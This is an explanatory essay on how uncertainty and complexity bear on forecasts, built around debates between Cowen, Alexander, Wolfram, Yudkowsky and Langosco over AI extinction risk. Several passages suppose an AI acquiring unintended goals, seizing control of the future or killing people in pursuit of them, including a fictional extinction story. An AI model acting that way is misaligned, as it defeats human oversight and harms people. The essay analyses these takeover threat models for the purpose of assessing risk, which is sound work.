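# Does a complicated world make a particular outcome more or less likely?

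## The argument, the reply and the probability behind them

When a forecaster calls an outcome improbable, people who hope or argue for it often reply that reality is too complicated for anyone to dismiss the outcome. Others answer that complexity is no reason to expect that particular outcome. The disagreement can arise in any forecast of something that has never happened before, and most recent examples concern advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

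Suppose a forecaster gives some result a 1% chance. A woman who wants that result says the future is messy, forecasts fail all the time, and the forecaster is far too confident. A man who thinks she is being wishful agrees that the future is messy. But she finds him arrogant when he adds that it could turn out in a great many ways, that her result is only one of them, and that messiness doesn't make that one more likely.

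The favoured outcome, the result a speaker hopes for or argues for, need not be pleasant, and often it is survival. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including human extinction, is "pretty unlikely". The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that this amounts to saying that we have no idea what will happen, so it will be fine. Cowen's wording is more guarded. He called extinction a distant possibility, gave no number, and defended going ahead partly on other grounds. Alexander added that people had for years reasoned the same way when the favoured outcome was no great change: nobody knows when AI will arrive, so it must be far off.

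Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, uses unpredictability to argue both ways about an AI catastrophe. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he says that years of dealing with messy AI systems have made him doubt the "clean-sounding stories" in which AI inevitably seizes power. He then says that many weird and unpredictable things can go wrong, so the danger is real. These claims are compatible, because a disaster can be a real danger without being inevitable. But unpredictability can lower one person's estimate of the chance of disaster and raise another's, so an argument from it needs a further premise to show which way the estimate should move.

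### Probability as degree of belief

In this dispute, a probability is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, for how strongly a person expects something given what they know. It can apply to an event that can't be repeated. For example, Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, reports his own "subjective Bayesian probability" of roughly 10% for an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

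Degrees of belief still have to fit together. The usual way to make them fit, which *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024) sets out formally, is to list the possible cases, give each a weight so that the weights sum to 1, and add up the weights of the cases in which a statement is true. Take tomorrow's weather, with these weights:

| | Wind | No wind |
|---|---|---|
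| Rain | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No rain | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The probability of rain is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the probability of rain and wind together is 0.2. The joint probability cannot exceed 0.3, because every case with both rain and wind is a case with rain. By the conjunction rule, two things together are never more probable than either one alone. Their joint probability is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Here, the probability of wind given rain is 2/3, so the joint probability is 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2.

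The same table gives the rule of total probability. The probability of wind is 0.5. The chance of rain is 0.2/0.5, or 40%, if the wind blows and 0.1/0.5, or 20%, if it does not. Weighting each figure by the chance of its condition gives the original answer, 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%. Any question can be split this way, by any condition that either holds or does not.

### Four senses of "complicated"

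People who say that the future is complicated may mean quite different things, and the differences matter for the arithmetic.

People who call the world complicated may mean that an outcome depends on many steps or parts. Whether this makes the outcome more or less likely depends on how the parts combine. A conjunctive outcome requires many things to all happen. Ten independent steps that each have a 90% chance of success have only a 35% chance of all succeeding. A disjunctive outcome requires only one of many things to happen. If there are ten independent ways for it to happen, each with a 10% chance, its probability is 65%. This is also the chance that at least one of the ten steps in the first example fails, so a project with many parts may be unlikely to succeed and, for the same reason, likely to fail.

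Some parts of a complicated system can also be irrelevant to the outcome. Amodei objects that pessimists imagine an AI with one narrow goal, when real systems are psychologically complex. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, answers that a superintelligence with a hundred wants would produce the same results as a superintelligence with one. Whether or not he is right about AI, extra parts change a forecast only where the outcome depends on them.

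Sometimes the prediction itself is complicated. By the conjunction rule, "Humanity survives because governments sign a treaty, the treaty holds for a decade and researchers use the decade well" cannot be more probable than "Humanity survives". The added details lower the probability of the story, but they don't change the probability of survival, which may happen in ways the story leaves out.

A third meaning is sensitivity to small differences. How a tossed coin lands depends on tiny variations in the flick of a thumb, so nobody can predict the result, yet everyone gives heads a probability of one half. Future of Life Institute's *Predicting the Future of Life* (2016) uses the coin to distinguish calibration from resolution. Forecasters are well calibrated when things happen about as often as their percentages imply, and their forecasts have high resolution when those percentages are close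 to 0 or 100. A forecast of 50% for a fair coin has excellent calibration and very low resolution. The article's other example is people who felt certain that they would win a $1.5 billion lottery, which is a forecast with high resolution but terrible calibration.

The two examples also bear on the man's reply. A lottery draw is as hard to foresee as a coin toss, but heads covers half of the possible results, while a single ticket covers a minute share of them. The difficulty of foreseeing the draw doesn't make that share any larger. A ticket's win is a narrow outcome, meaning that only a small share of the possible courses of events would produce it. Everyone agrees on the shares for a fair coin or an honest lottery, but people disagree about them for the future of a civilisation.

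Lastly, people may mean that many unknown causes are at work. With the coin, we know the causes and lack only their exact values. Unknown causes cast doubt on the forecaster's whole method, and philosophers and forecasters call this doubt model uncertainty. The woman in the conversation above probably has this most in mind when she says that forecasts fail.

### What doubt about a model does to a forecast

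Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes a hypothetical election model that puts the incumbent's chance of winning above 999,999,999 in a billion. A sensible reader would not bet at those odds, because the chance that somebody built the model badly is far greater than one in a billion, and the model's figure leaves that chance out.

The rule of total probability puts it back in. Split the question by whether the model is sound, and write c for the trust one has in it, that is, the probability that it is sound:

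P = c × (model's probability) + (1 − c) × (fallback probability)

The fallback probability is the probability a person gives the outcome after setting aside their own detailed model. Strictly, it is the outcome's probability assuming that the model is wrong. The two can differ because the model's failure may itself be evidence about the outcome.

If both speakers put 70% trust in the model behind the earlier 1% forecast, the model contributes 0.7 × 1% = 0.7% to each speaker's probability, whatever else they believe. The rest comes from the fallback.

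| Fallback probability | Contribution of the model | Contribution of the fallback | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 15% | 15.7% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.03% | 0.73% |

Depending on the fallback, the same doubt multiplies the forecast by almost sixteen, leaves it unchanged, or lowers it. Rearranging the formula shows that doubt moves the forecast from the model's figure toward the fallback by 1 − c of the distance between them, here 30%. The forecast can never move past the fallback, so if the fallback is 1%, even complete distrust of the model moves the forecast only to 1%.

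*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this rule to scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument about it is sound, then P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A), where the vertical bar means "given that" and ¬ means "not". A safety report gives only P(X | A). Suppose that figure is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

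Flaws in arguments are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues say a sound argument must meet three conditions: the background theory is adequate, the model built on it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. All three must hold, so by the conjunction rule, someone who is 90% confident in each ends up about 73% confident in the argument. Each condition has failed in practice. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15 because they had left out the contribution of one lithium isotope. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

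Ord and colleagues' main test case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One influential analysis had put the risk from an exotic form of matter below two in a billion for each year that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States ran. The argument took about thirty steps. If each step had only a one in ten thousand chance of error, they calculate, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake, which is far higher than the risk it reports. Critics did later find a flaw. The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be around to observe the alternative. But the flaw didn't mean that colliders were dangerous. The critics repaired the argument and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year.

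Doubt about a model doesn't always raise the probability of an unlikely outcome, so the paper supports the woman in the opening conversation less than it may seem to. The paper considers the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower an estimate, and concedes this for the general case. Doubt raises the estimates in its examples only because the reported figures are so tiny that practically any fallback estimate is higher. It lowers very high estimates. A figure of 1% is not tiny in this sense, because many narrow outcomes deserve a lower probability. If a model gives one of those outcomes 1%, doubt about the model lowers the forecast.

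Ord and colleagues also say that P(X | ¬A), the fallback probability, is the hardest term to estimate, and they show how much can depend on it. If the limit is set, for illustration, at 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, and the safety argument has a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, then the fallback probability of destroying the Earth must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume so low a value without an argument for it. A physicist who thinks that disaster would remain extremely improbable even if the safety report were wrong will disagree, and the formula cannot settle that disagreement.

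Arguments about AI have the same structure with much larger numbers. The forum post *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities) describes disputes in which the two sides put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and 0.5%, or at 90% and 10%. The side with the lower estimate typically says that the other has not allowed for its own uncertainty. According to the post, the two sides may be equally uncertain but expect different results if the detailed reasoning fails. For example, learning that a security engineer misunderstood a system they thought was insecure is no reason to feel safer.

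The post's author does make some allowance for model uncertainty, and sketches how a pessimist might go from 99% inside the model to 90% overall, adding that the numbers are illustrative and not the author's own. The pessimist could reach 90%, for example, with about an 18% chance that the model is wrong and a 50% probability of the outcome if it is, or with about a 9% chance that the model is wrong and a probability near zero if it is. A listener can't tell from the 90% alone which combination a forecaster had in mind, and a listener who discounts the 90% for model uncertainty counts the same doubt twice. For a related reason, *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends keeping two numbers separate, such as the 0.8 a person might give a claim on their own judgement and the 0.6 they might give it after allowing for what equally informed people think.

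One reader of the forum post objected that nobody can expect failure by default without a model, and that the model is what is in dispute. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who expects success by default. The formula shows only that doubt moves a forecast toward the fallback, so the disagreement is about what the fallback should be, whether people take it from past cases, an even split or something else. If the woman wants to raise the forecast from 1% to 10% while trusting the model at 70%, she has to defend a fallback of 31%, which she can't derive from the messiness of the future.

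## The view that a complicated future keeps an unlikely outcome open

Few people who say the future is too complicated to rule anything out explain why, but the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram does. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History* (2023), he argues that even someone who knew every rule governing a system often couldn't predict what it would do, and he draws some hopeful conclusions about AI from this.

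### Computational irreducibility

Some processes can be predicted without going through every step. If a lamp switches on and off once a second, anyone can work out whether it will be on after a million seconds. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible when the only way to learn what it will do is to go through every step.

A very simple program can behave this way. Wolfram's best-known example, Rule 30, works on a row of cells that are each white (0) or black (1). If a cell's left-hand neighbour is white, the cell will be black in the next row when it or its right-hand neighbour is black, or both are. If the left-hand neighbour is black, the cell will be black only when it and its right-hand neighbour are both white. Starting from a single black cell, the first five rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. Nobody has found a formula for the colours down the middle, which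 look random however long the program runs, but the left-hand edge of the pattern is always black. Wolfram calls predictable features like this "pockets of computational reducibility", and says every irreducible system contains infinitely many of them.

His explanation is that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple can carry out computations as sophisticated as those of a brain or a computer, so neither can work out what the system will do before it does it. This conjecture, which he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence, has not been proved.

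Wolfram says that if an AI's behaviour is irreducible, no set of rules can guarantee that it will never do anything bad. In his view, the only sure way to remove this "possibility of surprise" is to build a machine that can't use the full power of computation. He expects a world run partly by AIs to resemble the weather, with some predictable patterns and occasional unforeseeable shocks, like hurricanes or ice ages.

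He draws a more cheerful lesson for human history. He argues that there is always more to compute, so no finite amount of automation can make every discovery or invention, though he concedes that people may not care about what remains. He finds some support in US census records. In 1850 just over half of all jobs were in agriculture. Now only a few percent are, and the census lists jobs that did not exist in 1850, such as aircraft pilot and web developer.

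In the section "So Will It End Badly?", Wolfram discusses human survival, including the fear that an AI will improve itself until a single "apex intelligence" dominates everything else. He argues that irreducibility prevents this because it implies that no system can be best at everything, and some other possible system would always achieve more. He concludes that there will inevitably be an ecosystem of AIs with no single winner.

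That conclusion doesn't follow from the mathematics. Even if a better system always exists among all possible programs, one machine may outdo every other machine that anybody has built, for long enough to matter. Similarly, every finite list of numbers has a largest member even though there is no largest number. An ecosystem of AIs might also be unsafe for people. Competition among nations has produced no single winner, yet it has not protected the animals that lived where people wanted farmland. Wolfram concedes that the ecosystem may arrive only in the long run, that the present tendency to centralise AI carries a danger, and that AIs may inherit a "drive to win" from humans. He also points out that people evolved alongside nature and have had no such time to adapt to AIs.

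A forecaster can still assign probabilities to the outcomes of an irreducible process. In long runs of Rule 30, about half of the middle cells are black. A forecaster who knows this, but can't run the program, should give a distant middle cell a 50% chance of being black and a run of twenty black cells about one chance in a million. As with the lottery ticket, the difficulty of prediction doesn't make the unlikely outcome any likelier. Irreducible processes can also have predictable features, such as Rule 30's black edge. A pessimist can accept everything Wolfram says about irreducibility and still claim that human extinction is a predictable feature of our future.

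### Wolfram's conversation with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky makes roughly that claim, and he and Wolfram discussed it for more than four hours in November 2024. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's episode description, *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence because it may develop goals that diverge from human values. Wolfram acknowledged some risk but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky fears. He returned to irreducibility throughout. New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024) reports his remark that he has long been used to computers being smarter than he is, and that he regards the universe as smarter than he is too.

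Wolfram and Yudkowsky came closest to their real disagreement when they discussed the range of goals an AI might have. According to one listener's account, *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, Wolfram came to accept that an AI would probably end up with at least one goal that nobody intended. He then asked whether an arbitrary goal is, on average, lethal. His intuition was that possible goals are like the possible shapes of mollusc shells, each of which finds some place in its environment. If he is right, that is a reason to expect surprises to be survivable, and irreducibility alone does not provide one.

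Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable system would kill people in pursuit of almost any goal, because it would achieve that goal even if they died as a result. The listener also expects that, on the present course, AI will kill everyone, but couldn't see why almost every goal would lead an AI to kill people.

In *AI 90 The Wall*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) quotes a listener's live notes, in which Wolfram says that if people simply let computation run, most of what it does "will be things humans do not care about". The note-taker thought that this was enough to make Yudkowsky's case. It supports part of it, since such a process is unlikely to produce a good future by accident. But the process might also leave people alone, as much of nature does.

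Wolfram pressed Yudkowsky for an exact account of how extinction would happen. According to the same notes, Yudkowsky would not say which generation of models would cause it, and argued instead that a system trained to predict text will acquire goals other than prediction. A commenter on the first listener's post recalls Yudkowsky complaining, in effect, that he was reporting a forest fire while Wolfram wanted to define fire. MIRI (2025), the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes his objection to the phrase "AI risk", which is that nobody would call an asteroid heading straight for Earth "asteroid risk". But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's course, and the two men disagreed about whether anyone had done the equivalent for AI. According to the first listener, Wolfram ended by telling Yudkowsky to make his rough calculations more rigorous, because the two men did not share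 the intuition behind them.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Tyler Cowen reaches a similar position by arguing from history, without any theory of computation. He says that when the printing press was new, nobody could foresee how it would change the world, and that the same was true of fire and fossil fuels. The press enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also brought the writings of Lenin and Hitler and, he suggests, played a part in Europe's wars of religion. He says anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press "in a heartbeat". He infers from these cases that nobody can foresee the medium-term or long-term effects of AI either, and that people should distrust every specific scenario.

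A technology that had destroyed civilisation could not appear on anyone's list of past successes, which weakens the comparison. The same problem affects the use of the Earth's survival as evidence in the collider debate.

Cowen also has a theory about why intelligent people become pessimists. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so a catastrophe takes one word to describe ("boom!"), while describing a good future requires understanding how everything fits together. He thinks people grow more pessimistic the longer they argue about a future they imagine from scratch, and he is especially wary of "a nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories".

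This theory supports Cowen's view better than the printing press example does, because it implies that forecasters err in a particular direction. If catastrophes are easier to describe than recoveries, people who forecast by describing scenarios will overstate the danger, and readers should lower those forecasters' estimates of it. But there may also be more ways to destroy a civilisation than to preserve one, and forecasters who expect destruction may have noticed this. Cowen offers no way to tell how much of the pessimism comes from each source.

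### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander describes the safe uncertainty fallacy as inferring "it will be fine" from "we can't predict anything". His counterexample is an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, and few people would find that reassuring.

Alexander suggests that Cowen may be making a better argument. Inventions have never wiped out humanity, so without strong evidence, the chance that a new one will is close to zero. Alexander replies that the estimate depends on which past cases one chooses for comparison. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture. But by his count, a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times on the way to modern humans, and the earlier one always died out. The example is enough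 to show that the choice of comparison needs an argument, even though the palaeontology is loose and evolution is not engineering.

Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction is one of a hundred possibilities and so has a 1% chance. The aliens might instead want to study us, share their technology, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus. Alexander points out that anyone who could invent enough additional scenarios could then bring the estimate below 0.5%, although nothing about the starship has changed.

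The remaining possibility Alexander considers is a rule that people should treat an unproven danger as no danger. He recalls doctors who told the public there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, before anyone had studied the question.

These are good objections to the fallacy, but Cowen's post is a less clear example of it than Alexander suggests. Cowen expects a large absolute amount of harmful disruption and never says that everything will be fine. He also supports research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and has funded some of it. He argues for going ahead with AI by comparing the options. He expects some readers to ask whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land, and answers that nobody can stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. In his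 view, people will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, but with AI they at least get its benefits, which include help against other dangers and an American lead over China. Alexander quotes the passages before and after this argument but omits the argument.

Alexander is still right to reject Cowen's step from saying that all the possibilities are distant to concluding that the risk from AI "simply should not impress you very much". If every specific future is improbable, so is every specific future in which people survive. To know how worried to be, a person has to know how the total probability divides between survival and extinction. Alexander, who put the chance of extinction at 33%, complains that a "distant possibility" could mean 33%, 5 to 10% or 1%.

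Comparing the options also requires that number. In his reply to Cowen, Mowshowitz gives a hypothetical case in which everyone dies with 50% probability if America builds advanced AI quickly and with 75% probability if China builds it. Building it quickly in America could then be the better of two terrible choices, but the danger would not be distant. As for the plane, he says that if everyone must eventually board one, he would work on making it safer.

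Mowshowitz also rejects the claim that nobody could have predicted anything useful about past technologies. The first people to master fire could not have foreseen factories, but they might well have guessed that humans would harness more of nature and dominate the other animals. He thinks people can make a similarly broad forecast about AI, which is that systems much smarter and faster than people will take control of the future unless somebody prevents it. He does not put the chance of disaster as high as 99%, and he agrees with nearly everything Cowen says about technologies that are not themselves intelligent.

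Cowen's other remarks on the subject concern how convincing the pessimists are. Two months after the post, according to EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argued that the worriers need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state against a risk that is far from certain. In an interview quoted in Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he says he has "never been convinced" that AI will rise up and destroy the world. Neither remark answers Alexander's objection. Governments may be wise to demand a strong case before they restrict people's freedom, just as a jury can acquit a man it thinks is probably guilty, but this doesn't settle how likely the danger is.

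### When doubt makes an unlikely outcome likelier

A forecaster who gives an outcome a tiny probability should allow for the chance that their model is wrong, which usually raises the probability, sometimes by a lot. This argument is sound, and it is close to the ones that Cowen and Wolfram make.

Suppose polls give a candidate 44% of the vote in a two-party election, so she needs six more points to win. If polling errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, about two thirds of them are smaller than 2 points, and her chance of winning is about 0.13%. If the standard deviation is 4 points instead, her chance is 6.7%, about fifty times as high, even though there is no new evidence in her favor.

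Doubt about the polls helps her this much because any result above 50% is a win and the polls are as likely to understate her vote as to overstate it. If she has instead bet on a narrow outcome, such as a share between 50% and 50.1%, larger polling errors raise the chance of that result at first, but never above about 0.4%. If polls usually overstate support for candidates like her, learning that they are unreliable may lower her estimated chance of winning.

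Someone who appeals to complexity to defend a favoured outcome therefore needs a reason to think that surprises will help it often enough to beat the original forecast. Wolfram's census figures suggest one such reason. An observer in 1850 who foresaw that farm work would almost disappear, and who knew of nothing to replace it, might have predicted mass unemployment. Occupations that nobody had thought of would have proved that forecast wrong. They arose partly because people who left the land were looking for work and employers could profit by finding a use for them, so people had reason to seek out jobs among everything that machinery made possible.

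Much of the good that came from fire and the printing press has a similar explanation, which Mowshowitz doubts will carry over to AI. He argues that creation has so often won out over destruction because humans were the strongest intelligence around and mostly worked toward creation. If AI takes control, the record of unexpectedly good outcomes loses much of its value as evidence. Someone who expects people to keep control has more reason to rely on that record, but has to defend that expectation.

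People still hold versions of this view. Amodei's (2026) distrust of tidy stories about AI takeover is a cautious version, and Wolfram (2026) has reissued his essay as an ebook that still includes "So Will It End Badly?" In Wolfram's *Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM May 19 2026 Transcript* (2026), a viewer asks whether human oversight matters more as AI improves. Wolfram answers that people who expect many things to go wrong will watch an AI closely and keep it away from tasks where a mistake would matter. He says the trouble starts when people assume the AI will just get things right.

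## The view that complication adds nothing to a narrow outcome

People who defend a favoured outcome by pointing to complexity may have no reason to expect surprises to help it, except that many things could happen. Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 that if the outcome is narrow, the many possibilities make it less likely.

### Antipredictions

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, recalls a news story about a new national lottery in Australia. A reporter asked a man in the street his odds of winning. "Fifty-fifty," he said, "either I win or I don't." He was applying the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Yudkowsky applies the same principle to the possible draws. In a lottery that draws six numbers out of 45, a ticket covers one of 8,145,060 combinations.

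Yudkowsky calls a forecast like "You won't win the lottery" an antiprediction. It can sound like a claim to special knowledge, and a hopeful ticket holder may demand proof, but the forecaster has only declined to give extra weight to a small part of what could happen. The forecast sounds bold because the listener has been dwelling on that part. Another of his examples is aliens on television, many of whom have two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand. He thinks a person can say that real aliens won't look like that without knowing anything about them, because human bodies are a tiny share of the possible bodies.

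He also antipredicts that aliens won't have a sense of humour. One commenter objected that useful traits may turn up in many kinds of mind, and that humans probably have a good portion of them. Rhyme, for example, makes a poem easier to remember for any creature in whose memory one word calls up others that sound like it, even though it may look like a human quirk. Another commenter replied that there are probably many other ways to solve whatever problem humour solves, and that a solitary species would have little use for it. Both commenters had to stop counting possible minds and discuss how minds come about, because evolution doesn't pick traits at random the way a lottery machine picks balls.

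Yudkowsky's most ambitious example is about how fast an AI might improve itself. People are startled to hear that an AI could go from below human ability to far above it in less than a week. He answers that a week seems short only to creatures who think at human speed. A week contains about 10<sup>49</sup> Planck times (a Planck time is far shorter than any interval physicists can measure), and the durations people are used to have no special place on a scale running from the Planck time to the age of the universe. He then imagines an AI whose processors perform two billion operations a second. An improvement that takes between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>19</sup> sequential operations would last between about six days and 160 years. He says this range is fairly narrow, so an AI that improves itself explosively at all will probably take less than a week or more than a century, and a faster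 AI would overtake any that took a century.

Yudkowsky's scale covers about 61 powers of ten and the range covers four, so spreading the probability evenly over powers of ten gives the range about 7%. If the forecaster spreads it evenly over years instead, nearly all of it goes to periods longer than a century, and the startling forecast disappears. Yudkowsky calls the example "a pretty naive version" of the argument. A commenter added that he kept arguing that explosive improvement was possible and implying that this proved it inevitable.

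Yudkowsky trusts an antiprediction more when several arguments support it and any one of them would be enough. He quotes an observation that lawyers avoid this form of argument. Few prosecutors tell a jury that the defendant killed either to hide an embezzlement, out of jealousy, or over a blocked promotion. But the claim that he had at least one of these motives must be at least as probable as the claim that he had any particular one. The broader claim sounds weaker because the speaker seems not to know what happened.

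### Hard calls and easy calls

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares later used the lottery in their book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In its introduction, *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, they distinguish what nobody can foresee from what is predictable from the right angle. Quirk's review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes the central passage, which uses an ice cube as an example alongside the lottery ticket. Nobody can predict where each molecule of the cube will be ten minutes after it drops into hot water, but the cube will melt. In such cases, Yudkowsky and Soares write, "we know where almost all paths lead".

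Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the path to be simple. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on their book's website, they say that the true future will be "deeply strange" and full of messy, contingent details, as the present would seem to someone from 1925. The book contains a story in which an AI called Sable causes human extinction, but they say the story is not a forecast and sketch other ways it could have begun. Somebody might give AIs a better long-term memory. Progress might stall for years until a new algorithm revives it. Or AIs might spread slowly through the economy, with people patching each problem, until the AIs could push humanity aside if they worked together. They expect the same ending each time, and they consider an ending easy to predict when almost all paths lead to it.

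Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in *One Extinction Scenario* that adding details to any one story soon makes it very improbable, as the conjunction rule requires. But if 95% of the probability belongs to stories that end the same way, that ending has a probability of 95%. So they can accept everything the woman in the opening conversation says about messiness, and agree that every detailed account of extinction is unlikely. They disagree with her about how much of the probability belongs to stories that end in extinction.

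Yudkowsky had earlier made the same point with chess. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he says that he can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, against a weaker player he calls Mr. G, but he can predict that the game will end in a position where Kasparov has won.

Each of these easy calls rests on knowledge. The lottery's rules make every combination equally likely, people have watched a great deal of ice melt, and Kasparov has a long record of winning. A chess game also has two opponents and an agreed definition of losing, and critics of the comparison ask why anyone should assume that humanity and its AIs will face each other like that. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, written for the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should be full of evidence that building superintelligence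 will kill everyone, but isn't.

Quirk is more sympathetic but objects that the physics examples suggest the certainty of a natural law. Quirk searched the book for its easy calls and accepts two of them, that artificial minds will exceed human ones and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. Quirk is less persuaded that it would choose to, and thinks people should not build one whether the probability is 10%, 50% or 90%. Quirk also lists an easy call that failed. Anyone would have expected Vesna Vulović to die in a 1972 plane crash, but she survived, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention her at the end of the book as a reason for hope.

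### When failure is the default

Nobody is trying to save a melting ice cube, but people will be trying to make AI go well, so a forecaster also has to judge how often such efforts succeed. Lauro Langosco, an AI safety researcher, discusses this in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (June 2023), the forum post that is the source of the earlier example of two people who give different probabilities of catastrophe. He calls them Alice and Bob. Alice says that every plausible scenario she has thought of ends with AI taking over, and Bob thinks she is overconfident.

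Langosco thinks they differ because they see building AGI as different kinds of undertaking. He calls modern aviation default-success. Accidents are rare and usually need several independent failures at once, such as bad weather, a breakdown in communication and a pilot who misuses a checklist. A new computer program is default-failure. It usually crashes on its first run, and if the author fixes the first bug, the second is enough to crash it again. He finds default failure where people attempt something for the first time and where a competent adversary is trying to break what they made. He thinks both conditions hold for AGI.

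Suppose a program has five suspected bugs, each with an 80% chance of being real and each fatal if it is. The program then has a 1 in 3,125 chance of running properly the first time. If the programmer learns that one suspected bug is harmless, the chance rises to 1 in 625, which is still very low. For the same reason, Alice can admit that she is probably wrong about something and remain almost as pessimistic.

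The calculation assumes that the bugs are independent. One commenter on the post described people worrying about an enormous bomb made from a chemical that nobody has yet produced. The commenter questioned whether anyone could manufacture or store the chemical and whether it would react at all, not how easily someone could defuse the bomb. If one of those assumptions fails, every danger that depends on it disappears. Similarly, if there is a 10% chance that all five suspected bugs come from one misreading and the program is fine, the program has at least a 10% chance of working. Alice's list of dangers supports high confidence only to the extent that the dangers don't share a doubtful premise.

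Yudkowsky has compared building advanced AI to building a first rocket. He says the engineers will certainly be wrong about something, but it would be surprising if their mistake sent the rocket twice as high on half the fuel. A forum commenter similarly said of AGI that engineers don't solve a problem just because it turns out weirder than they expected, and that almost all courses of action still fail to produce the result they want. Both comparisons work well for mistakes about how the machine behaves. But someone estimating a project's difficulty in advance can also list problems that never arise, and discovering that mistake makes the project look easier.

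Langosco's historical example is the covid pandemic. In February 2020 some people gave a probability of about 90% that it would be a disaster. Like everyone, they got many details wrong, but these mattered little and they were right about the disaster. The example shows that a confident forecast of disaster in a new situation can be reasonable, but not how often such forecasts are right, since he chose it after the result was known. The forecasters also had evidence besides the novelty of the virus, because they could see infections multiplying and had experience of earlier epidemics.

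Langosco also argues that an estimate of 90% is not much harder to reach than one of 10%. The usual risk of extinction from a new technology is close to zero, so anyone who says even 30% is already relying heavily on their own reasoning, and needs to trust it only a little more to say 90%. This argument is partly right. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Going from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 111, and going from 10% to 90% multiplies them by 81. Someone with enough evidence for the first step may well find enough for the second.

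But the formula for model uncertainty gives a different answer. Suppose Alice's model puts catastrophe at 99%, and her fallback probability, the one she would use if the model is wrong, is 0.1%. She needs to trust her model at about 10% to reach an overall forecast of 10%, at 30% to reach 30%, and at 91% to reach 90%. If she trusts it at only 30% and still forecasts 90%, she has to defend a fallback of 86%, far above the near-zero risk of an ordinary new technology. She would be claiming that failure is the default even if her detailed reasoning is wrong.

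Langosco's illustrative pessimist lowers the probability of a bad outcome from 99% to 90% after thinking of specific surprises that could help. Regulation might delay AGI by ten years. Better tools for inspecting AI systems might produce convincing demonstrations of the danger, or more scientists might take it seriously and work on it. Each scenario is unlikely, and some need many things to go better than expected, but there are many of them. Twenty mutually exclusive scenarios with a probability of 0.5% each would add up to the 10% chance of a good outcome. An optimist can also use Yudkowsky's reasoning about extinction, that many separate routes can lead to the same outcome.

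Langosco would rather people were uncertain about particular parts of their models than about everything in general, and he can explain how each of his own doubts moves his forecast. He doesn't know what the first AI to surpass human scientists will be able to do, which makes him more pessimistic because any safety plan that depends on guessing its abilities will probably fail. He also doubts that governments will agree to a long ban on large training runs, but because he isn't sure, he is more optimistic than he would be if he knew they would do nothing.

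### Yudkowsky on the charge of overconfidence

Yudkowsky has long been willing to bet on his forecast. A commenter called Unknown on his 2008 post predicted that somebody would build a superintelligent AI without attending to its safety and that the world would not end. Yudkowsky accepted $10 from Unknown and promised to pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if that happened. If we ignore interest, the bet is good for him only if he thinks Unknown's scenario has less than a 1% chance of happening, though a $10 stake is weak evidence of anyone's beliefs.

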